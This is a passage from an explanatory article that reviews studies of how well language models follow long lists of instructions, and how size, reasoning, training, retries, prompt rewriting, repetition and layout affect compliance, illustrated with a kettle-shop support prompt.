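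Qwen3's scores rose unevenly with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the six scores were 27.9%, 30.2%, 44.0%, 37.9%, 50.7% and 43.8%. The 4B model did about as well as the 32B one, and the 14B model outscored both. With only 420 prompts, a gap of six or seven points could be partly chance, but there is little sign of a dependable gain above 4B.

Fu and colleagues found a steadier rise in DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's written reasoning. The Qwen versions' scores rose from 17.1% at 1.5B to 26.4%, 39.3% and then 42.6% at 32B. But these models differ in more than size, because DeepSeek built the two smallest from Qwen models specialized in mathematics, which follow instructions poorly, and the two largest from general ones.

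The results for added context are similar. Lee and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, on questions preceded by distracting text. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, but the only large improvement was from 4B to 8B, and the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically.

### A higher start or a slower decline

A larger model could do better because it misses fewer instructions even when a prompt has only one, or because its miss rate rises more slowly as the prompt grows. A user with three rules benefits mostly from the first advantage, but a user with 50 also needs the second.

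We can't tell from the all-instructions rate alone whether size slows the decline, because a small lead on each instruction can grow into a large one over a longer list, even if neither model gets worse at any instruction. We also have to look at per-instruction rates.

On Xu and colleagues' program-checked tasks, larger size seems to raise the success rate with a single instruction, but not the share of that rate a model keeps when given more instructions. With three instructions, the 4B, 9B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5 all kept between 36% and 38% of their single-instruction success rates. The smaller Gemma 4 model kept 34% and the larger one 31%. These shares are rough, since the 4B Qwen model passed only about 15 of the 215 three-instruction tasks.

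The per-instruction rates show a similar pattern. Qwen3.5 27B followed instructions 10.5 percentage points more often than the 4B model on tasks with one instruction, but only 4.4 points more often on tasks with three. The larger Gemma model's lead fell from 6.1 points to 1.1. The three-instruction tasks contain a different mix of instructions, so I wouldn't read this as proof that the advantage of size shrinks as instructions are added, but there is no sign here that it grows.

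On the judged tasks, as lists grew from one to three instructions to 10 to 14, Qwen3.5 27B kept 58% of its pass rate and the 4B model kept 45%. Neither model became less reliable per instruction, since both per-instruction rates rose by about two points. The gap in pass rates widened because the larger model missed about a quarter fewer instructions on both short and long lists, and that difference adds up over a dozen instructions. In the Gemma family, the larger model scored higher than the smaller one on short lists (78.0% to 73.3%) but lower on long ones (38.3% to 41.5%).

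So for following instructions, larger models mostly start from a higher level of performance. The evidence that size also slows the decline as the load grows is better when the load is something other than instructions, though it has gaps.

Chen and colleagues' counting tasks used only items that both gpt-oss models had got right one at a time, so the larger model's 7.5-point lead must come from a slower decline, not a higher starting level. What it did better is less clear. When models listed a verdict on each item before giving the total, the larger model got at least one verdict wrong in 16.2% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. In those runs, the larger model also made more mistakes, 37.5 on average against 11.8. It may be better at adding up the verdicts and finishing the answer.

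Model size had a clearer effect on how much the instructions impaired mathematics in Fu and colleagues' test. Every Qwen3 model solved fewer problems when it also had instructions to follow, but the loss was generally smaller in the larger models.

| Qwen3 model | Correct without instructions | Correct with instructions | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41.0% | 32.1% | 21.5% |
| 1.7B | 62.4% | 51.2% | 17.9% |
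| 4B | 68.1% | 58.6% | 14.0% |
| 8B | 69.5% | 66.4% | 4.4% |
| 14B | 71.4% | 64.3% | 10.0% |
| 32B | 72.6% | 70.0% | 3.6% |

The R1-Distill models show the same trend. The loss falls from 40% at 1.5B to 19% at 32B in the Qwen versions, and from 39% at 8B to 24% at 70B in the Llama versions. Larger models may lose less partly because the problems are easier for them. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the four models that Fu and colleagues examined more closely, instructions did more damage on primary-school problems than on competition problems. In larger models, accuracy on the task seems to hold up better than instruction following. In the shop's case, the reply would get the warranty right but still have four bullets.

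In a comparison of two Qwen3 reasoning models from Lee and colleagues' main results, the extra parameters helped the larger model ignore irrelevant text, but not misleading text written to fit the question. The smaller model has 4 billion parameters, and the larger has 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. They score almost the same on clean prompts, 62.7 and 63.5 on an ordinary average of the 11 tests. Random documents cut the smaller model's average to 49.0 and the larger model's to 54.4, while misleading passages cut both to about 40.

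### Reasoning at the same size

Some models let the user switch reasoning on and off, so size and training stay the same. Other pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models are the same size but were trained separately, so comparing them measures the combined effect of reasoning and training.

| Models | Test | Without reasoning (or low effort) | With reasoning (or high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
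| Qwen3.5 9B, off and on | Xu and colleagues | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, off and on | Xu and colleagues | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low and high effort | Xu and colleagues | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-Instruct and Qwen3-Thinking | Chen and colleagues | 37.9% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39.0% | 67.5% |

The first three rows give the cleanest comparisons, and in them reasoning adds more than size does in the same model families. Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning beats the 27B model without it by almost six points. But reasoning made the Qwen answers about eight times as long. If the computation for an answer is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the 9B model with reasoning uses two and a half to three times as much as the 27B model without it.

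The gain from reasoning also depends on the settings. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen3.5 9B reason while always picking the most probable next token, it fell into loops and used all 32,000 tokens it was allowed on 907 of the 1,245 tasks (73%). With the settings Alibaba recommends, this happened on 2.1% of them. A developer who turned on reasoning without changing the other settings would have concluded that reasoning makes the model much worse.

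Xu and colleagues report the gain from reasoning only for all tasks together, so we can't tell whether reasoning improves starting performance or slows the decline. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, Qwen3-Instruct and DeepSeek V3 had answered every item in the sample correctly when given each one alone, so the reasoning models could not have started higher. The reasoning models' lead of about 30 points must therefore come from a slower decline as items were added.

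The ranking stayed much the same when every model was asked to list its verdicts, which gave the non-reasoning models room to work through the items one by one too. The reasoning models' advantage therefore did not come only from having that room. With the lists, DeepSeek V3 got at least one verdict wrong in 29.6% of runs and the reasoning model R1 in 21.0%. The rates were 29.4% for the non-reasoning Qwen3 model and 16.0% for the reasoning one. Some of the difference within each pair must come from training, since DeepSeek trained R1 further from the same base model as V3, and Alibaba trained its two models separately.

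On tasks like this, reasoning can outweigh a large difference in size. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b beat DeepSeek V3 by 22 points with about a thirtieth of the parameters.

More reasoning may backfire when the prompt contains misleading text. Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times and sorted the five answers by length. On clean prompts, the longer answers were worse on two tests and better on two others. With misleading passages added, the longer answers were worse on all four. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this, because every question contributes an answer to each length group. However, a model might write more because it has already been misled, in which case the extra length didn't cause the error. The experiment also compares more reasoning with less, so it doesn't show whether some reasoning is better than none.

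### When training for reasoning weakens compliance

Fu and colleagues argue that training models to reason well makes them worse at following instructions. They tested this by training four small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in several ways. In one, the model imitated 18,000 worked solutions written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. In another, *reinforcement learning*, the model tried problems itself and training reinforced whatever led to correct answers. The table gives results for the two general-purpose models, with mathematics scores averaged over several tests.

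| Training | 7B: all instructions met | 7B: mathematics | 1.5B: all instructions met | 1.5B: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.0% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement | 7.6% | 32.8% | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement only | 10.5% | 28.4% | 9.5% | 14.6% |
| Reinforcement with a bonus for format | 14.5% | 24.8% | 11.0% | 11.2% |

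All four models followed these instructions poorly before they were trained on worked solutions. After that training, the 7B model lost half its compliance, the only large drop of the four. The 1.5B model lost at most two percentage points, or nine of 420 prompts, and the two models specialized in mathematics, which started below 10%, lost between one and two points.

The last row suggests that the loss comes more from what the training rewards than from reasoning itself. The bonus for putting the reasoning between the required markers was unrelated to the instructions in the test, yet it recovered most of what the 7B model had lost. It also made the model somewhat worse at mathematics. No version of the training rewarded the model for following the user's instructions about the form of its answer.

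Longer reasoning also seems to make models follow instructions less well. Fu and colleagues made a 1.5B model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The share of individual instructions it followed fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight. They also trained the same model with different limits on reasoning length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed all instructions on 19.0% of prompts and scored 28.7% in mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%.

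One explanation is that instructions lose influence when a long stretch of reasoning separates them from the answer. In support of this, repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its mathematics score fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

Later models don't seem to become less compliant when they reason. Both Qwen3.5 models improved by 12 points or more with reasoning on, and in Camassa and Shiller's experiments GPT-5.2 followed its instruction far better despite contrary examples when it reasoned. But these results come from switching reasoning on in finished models. Neither study compared a model before and after it learned to reason, so training for reasoning might still reduce a current model's compliance somewhat, with other parts of its training then restoring it. The later results do rule out the stronger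 reading of Fu and colleagues' title, that more reasoning must mean less control.

### Training against overload and distraction

If compliance depends on what training rewards, the obvious remedy is to reward compliance. The AdvancedIF paper (He et al.) also trained models this way, with rewards based on checklists like those in its test. RECAST (Guo et al., 2025) uses prompts with more than 13 instructions and bases the reward on checks by a program.

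Neither approach necessarily slows the decline. A model that learns to miss fewer instructions of every kind will follow every instruction in a list more often, even if its miss rate still rises just as much with each added instruction. Vasileva points out that RECAST reports results in four broad difficulty bands instead of at each instruction count, so readers can't calculate the rate of decline.

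Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of training on the same prompts, which contained distracting text (random documents, old conversations and misleading passages). The first trained the model to imitate good answers. The second used reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer. The third also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt between special markers while it reasoned. The table shows the models' simple average scores over the 11 tests on questions with misleading passages.

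| Model | No added training | Imitation | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and the useful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Imitation seriously harmed both Qwen models, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting skills they already had. Reinforcement learning improved the two smaller models by between 8 and 16 points with both rewards. After this training, the 4B and 8B models did slightly better than the untrained 30B model, which averages 40.5 with misleading passages in the paper's main results.

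That last comparison needs care because the same paper lists the untrained 30B model at 50.3 in its table on training. The paper doesn't explain this difference of almost ten points, which is four times the 30B model's gain from training. The gains for the smaller models are large enough to be credible, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same baseline in both tables.

Lee and colleagues report that the training also improved scores on prompts with nothing added. Some of the gain therefore comes from the model being better overall, and it is unclear how much comes from resisting distraction.

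## Can prompt changes or extra attempts recover the loss?

If the shop must keep its current model, the developer can still change the prompt or use more computation for each answer. Whether these remedies work is also evidence about why answers fail. If answers fail because a long list of rules is disorganized, tidying the list or planning the answer first should help. If they fail because small separate errors add up, tidying should make little difference, but extra attempts should help because one of them may avoid every error.

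### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. In the first, the model wrote a plan before its answer, and a control run had the same output limit but no request for a plan. In the second, the model got its answer back to check and revise. In the third, the model answered five times, and the prompt counted as a success if any answer met every instruction.

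Asking for a plan made no difference overall. In the curves fitted to the results, the per-instruction rate with eight instructions was 64% with or without a plan. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with a plan: its limit, the instruction count at which fewer than half of its answers meet every instruction, fell from eight to seven. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always wrote the plan when asked, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so only 56% of the time. Models that already reason before answering may have little use for a separate plan, so planning could still help a model that doesn't reason.

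Self-correction helped the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, most, raising its share of perfect answers by 11.5 points. GPT-5.5 gained 3.7 points, and Opus 4.7 did not improve. Vasileva attributes the gains to the second pass fixing answers that had only just failed. DeepSeek may also have gained because the second pass gave it another output allowance, which it badly needed.

Giving GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick five attempts instead of one raised the share of prompts they solved by 22 to 24 percentage points at the instruction count where extra attempts helped most. Opus 4.6's limit rose from three instructions to five. This is a useful gain, but five attempts cost about five times as much as one, and the limit is still low.

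### Why five attempts gained less than expected

If a model has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. For these models, the formula predicts gains of 51 to 54 points, more than twice what Vasileva measured. The five answers to a prompt almost always differed in wording, but each model tended to fail the same prompts every time.

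An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts over 100 prompts. If it has a 30% chance on every prompt, five attempts at each will solve about 83 of them. But suppose it always solves 20 of the prompts, never solves another 40, and has a 25% chance per attempt on the remaining 40. It still succeeds on 30% of attempts, but five attempts at each prompt solve only about 51, because extra attempts help only on the 40 it sometimes solves.

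This fits Vasileva's other finding, that misses on different instructions within an answer are nearly independent. A wrong word count barely predicts whether the answer also broke the rule on sentence order, though failure on the first answer is a strong sign that the second will fail too.

### Room to finish the answer

A larger output allowance helped DeepSeek V4 Pro as much as any of the three remedies. Its limit rose from three instructions to five without a plan or second attempt, and the drop in its per-instruction rate with each added instruction shrank from about 27% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.7 also ranked far lower in Vasileva's test when its reasoning used up the tokens meant for the answer.

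Failures caused by incomplete answers have little to do with how many instructions a model can handle. They are also the cheapest to fix, since a higher output limit costs more only when the model uses the extra tokens. When a model's answers break rules, developers should first check whether the answers are complete.

### Repairing answers and splitting the work

To benefit from five attempts, someone has to pick out the good one. Vasileva's program could do this perfectly because it checked every instruction. With a judge model in that role, the gain can be much smaller, as Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found. They gave 538 requests from IFEval up to ten compatible instructions each and compared several ways of repairing a first answer:

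- **Detect and repair.** A judge lists the broken instructions, and the model rewrites the answer once.
- **Best of five rewrites.** The model writes five new versions, and the judge picks the one that seems to follow the most instructions.
- **Split and merge.** The model fixes each broken instruction in a separate call, and a final call merges the results.

Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the five open models, followed 66% of its instructions when given ten. When the same model judged five rewrites and picked the best, the rate rose to 70%. When a program picked the rewrite instead, the rate reached 75%, so the judge's mistakes lost about half of the possible gain. The judge gave the right verdict on only 73% of instructions.

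Even when the model follows 75% of the instructions, nearly every answer misses at least one. If misses are independent, the share of answers that follow all ten instructions rises from 1.6% to 2.8% with the judge and to 5.6% with the program.

Split and merge needed much more computation than detect and repair and brought only a small improvement, while best of five brought a larger one with less computation. Explaining to the model why it had broken each instruction made the repair slightly worse. Writing five fresh answers took slightly less computation than rewriting the first one five times but improved results less, which suggests that fixing a draft is easier for models than starting again. The repairs rarely made the model stray from the request itself, adding at most seven such cases among the 538. The models tested are all old now.

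Elder and colleagues also offer a score that developers can use to predict when a new instruction will be hard to combine with existing ones. The model answers prompts containing two of the instructions at a time, and the score adds up how often it fails at least one. Prompts with high scores did worse even after repair, but the relationship weakened as lists grew (a correlation of −0.79 with two instructions and −0.37 with ten). The average score rises from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten because the formula adds up over partners, and each instruction in a list of ten has nine partners instead of one. The score per partner barely changes (0.24 and 0.23), so a typical pair is no harder to satisfy in the longer list, although Elder and colleagues suggest that the higher total reflects growing conflict.

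Split and merge divides only the repair between calls, so the model still has to handle the whole list in its first draft. Eliav goes further and advises dividing lists of more than about 40 rules, but leaves testing this to future work. *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes a system closer to this approach, in which several models rephrase, split, merge and reorder the instructions and a judge scores the results. The system needs a series of calls, some to a 70-billion-parameter model, and its developers say this makes it poorly suited to applications that must answer quickly. There seems to be no published comparison, at equal cost, of one long prompt with the same rules divided over several calls.

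### Having a model rewrite the list

Anand and Chattaraj tested organization more directly than Vasileva did. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list of instructions before another model used it, following these steps:

1. Group the instructions by type, with reasoning first, then content, structure, word choice, length and format.
2. Merge instructions that overlap.
3. Where two instructions conflict, say which one has priority.
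4. Present the result as a numbered checklist with headings.
5. End with a reminder to verify every item.

The rewriting model could not add or remove instructions. The rewrite takes one call, and a developer can reuse the new list for every customer, so the cost per answer hardly changes.

On average, across lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's per-instruction rate by 11.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Two control versions tested simpler explanations for the gains. One lengthened the original list with padding, and the other sorted it by category without rewording anything. The table gives the share of instructions followed in lists of 20.

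| Version of the list | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Rewritten | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |
| Padded | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Sorted by category | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |

Padding and sorting did almost nothing for GPT-5-mini, so its improvement came from the rewriting itself, though it still missed two thirds of the instructions. For Gemini, padding alone produced more than half of the gain at this length. Sonnet did best with the original list and lost 13 to 14 points with either control, so developers have reason to be wary of tidying a prompt that already works on a strong model.

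These gains may not carry over to a list without contradictions. Anand and Chattaraj's lists contained pairs of rules that couldn't both be followed, and a note saying which rule has priority is especially useful there. They didn't test the rewrite with only the priority notes removed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them. Vasileva removed impossible combinations and found no benefit from planning, which is consistent with the notes producing much of the gain. Anand and Chattaraj also didn't compare the rewrite with a list that a competent person had written carefully from the start.

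To see whether the benefit depends on a model's strength, they repeated the test with smaller and larger models from each developer, using lists of 20. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model size | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Haiku: +9.0 | GPT-5-nano: +6.0 | Flash-Lite: +7.0 |
| Middle | Sonnet: −6.7 | GPT-5-mini: +11.8 | Flash: +5.0 |
| Largest | Opus: −2.0 | GPT-5.5: +4.0 | Pro: −1.0 |

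The rewrite helped all three of the smallest models but only one of the largest. Across the nine models, those that did better with the original list tended to gain less (rank correlation −0.85). Anand and Chattaraj suggest that strong models work out the list's structure themselves, while weak ones need it written out. The evidence for this is thin because each model had only one run. GPT-5.5 is also newer than the two smaller OpenAI models, so the OpenAI column doesn't isolate the effect of size. Because the gain is measured from the original score, an unluckily low original score makes a model look both weaker and more improved.

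### Repeating the instructions

Repetition should help if models fail because they lose track of instructions far back in the prompt. Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *MMMT-IF*, tested this with conversations about images that ran for up to 20 turns. The user added up to six lasting instructions along the way, such as to start every sentence with S or use at most four sentences. People who wrote reference answers followed 94% of the instructions. The models did much worse, but improved when the researchers repeated all the instructions at the end of the prompt:

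| Model | Instructions followed | With all instructions repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

The task and the number of instructions stayed the same, so a large part of these failures came from trouble finding the instructions rather than trouble satisfying them together. The repetition also made the models more consistent, raising the share of turns on which all four of a model's attempts were perfect from 16% to 43%.

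Newer models probably have less to gain, because models that broke an instruction in Zhu and Yuan's conversations could usually restate it when asked. Nobody seems to have repeated the MMMT-IF experiment with current models.

Mittal's prompt with a reminder at the end kept compliance with a single format instruction at 90% or more, but it became unreliable with several format instructions. This would make sense if a reminder stops a model from overlooking a rule but can't make five rules easier to combine. However, the reminder version changed several things at once, and Mittal didn't test them separately.

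### Layout and placement

Developers often write rules in Markdown, with headings and bullets, hoping that models will follow them better. Eliav gave five models the same rules in Markdown, plain text, flowing prose and a table. The share of rules followed in Markdown was usually within two or three percentage points of the share in plain text, and neither format was consistently better. The clearest difference was for Qwen 35B, which scored 4.8 points higher with plain text when given 160 rules.

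With 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance rate was 10.7 percentage points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain text, and 15 points lower when they were in a table. Many of the failed responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking of the rules. The other four models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text results.

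Eliav also compared putting the rules in the system message with putting them in the user's message. With 160 rules, the user's message was better for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 6.6 points) and Qwen 35B (5.1), but worse for Gemini 3.5 Flash (8.7) and Qwen 27B (1.8). Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. A developer can easily try both positions, but the one that works better for one model may not be better for another.

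The layout of a long reference text also affects recall. In Eliav's catalogue of fictional facts, plain text was by far the worst layout for Haiku at 128,000 tokens and the best for Sonnet 5 at 512,000. Plain text also uses the fewest tokens, since the same facts take 26% more in Markdown and 37% more in tables. The shop's nine-page booklet is much shorter, so its layout should hardly affect recall.

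### Does the order of the list matter?

Distyl AI's *IFScale* project page reports that models favor earlier instructions, though the effect seems to depend on the length of the list. According to Kutomanov, order matters little with few instructions and most at 150 to 200, where models break late instructions noticeably more often than early ones. In longer lists, the errors spread evenly again.

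In the business-style prompts of Purpura and colleagues, which had up to 20 instructions, the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did better on early instructions, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later ones. The advantage for early instructions may come partly from how the researchers calculated it. Their figure for the first position averages over lists of every length, but the figure for the twentieth comes only from lists of 20, which models find harder. Later positions would therefore look worse even if order had no effect. This can't explain why the other three models did better on later instructions.

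Vasileva avoided this problem by shuffling every list and comparing positions only among prompts with the same number of instructions. The correlation between position and success had an average magnitude of 0.029, and its sign varied with the number of instructions. This is the best evidence on order in short lists, and it suggests that someone with a dozen compatible rules needn't worry about their order.

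Jie Zeng and colleagues found in 2025, according to Vasileva, that the order of instructions could change performance by up to 25%. In Anand and Chattaraj's test, sorting a list of 20 instructions by category lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by almost 13 points. Order may matter more when rules conflict. If a list has a dozen pairs of rules that can't both be followed, the order could affect which rule in each pair the model follows. In a list of more than a hundred items, putting the essential ones first is a sensible precaution.

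### The kettle prompt for a weak and a strong model

Suppose the shop uses a small, cheap model that often breaks one of its eight rules. The developer could rewrite the list along the lines that helped GPT-5-mini:

> **Content**
> 1. Use only facts from the warranty booklet.
> 2. Include the phrase "proof of purchase".
>
> **Style**
> 3. Write in English, in a warm but professional tone, without exclamation marks.
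>
> **Length and format**
> 4. Use at most 120 words in total, including the bullets and the closing question.
> 5. Include exactly three bullet points.
> 6. End with "Can I help with anything else?"
>
> Before you answer, check every item.

The rewrite would probably help only modestly, because Anand and Chattaraj found gains of more than ten points for GPT-5-mini only in lists of 12 or more, and the shop's rules don't contradict one another. But it takes almost no effort, and the developer can measure its effect on a few hundred old questions. Repeating the list after the booklet takes just as little effort and is worth trying on a model that fails to use earlier text.

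Next, the shop's software can run the six program checks on every answer and ask for a rewrite when one fails. If the model follows each of the six rules 90% of the time, and misses are independent, 53% of its first answers will pass. Five independent attempts would raise that to 98%. If the extra attempts brought only two fifths of the expected gain, as in Vasileva's test, about 71% would pass, and the shop would still have to send more than a quarter of its replies to a person or a better model.

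For a strong model, the evidence favors keeping the original list unchanged. The developer should allow enough output for both the reasoning and the answer, run the same six checks, and ask for a rewrite only after a failure. If the model follows each rule 99% of the time, about 94% of first answers pass all six checks, so checking and rewriting add only about 6% to the number of calls. The checks can't catch a polite, correctly formatted reply that gives the customer the three-year warranty on toasters.
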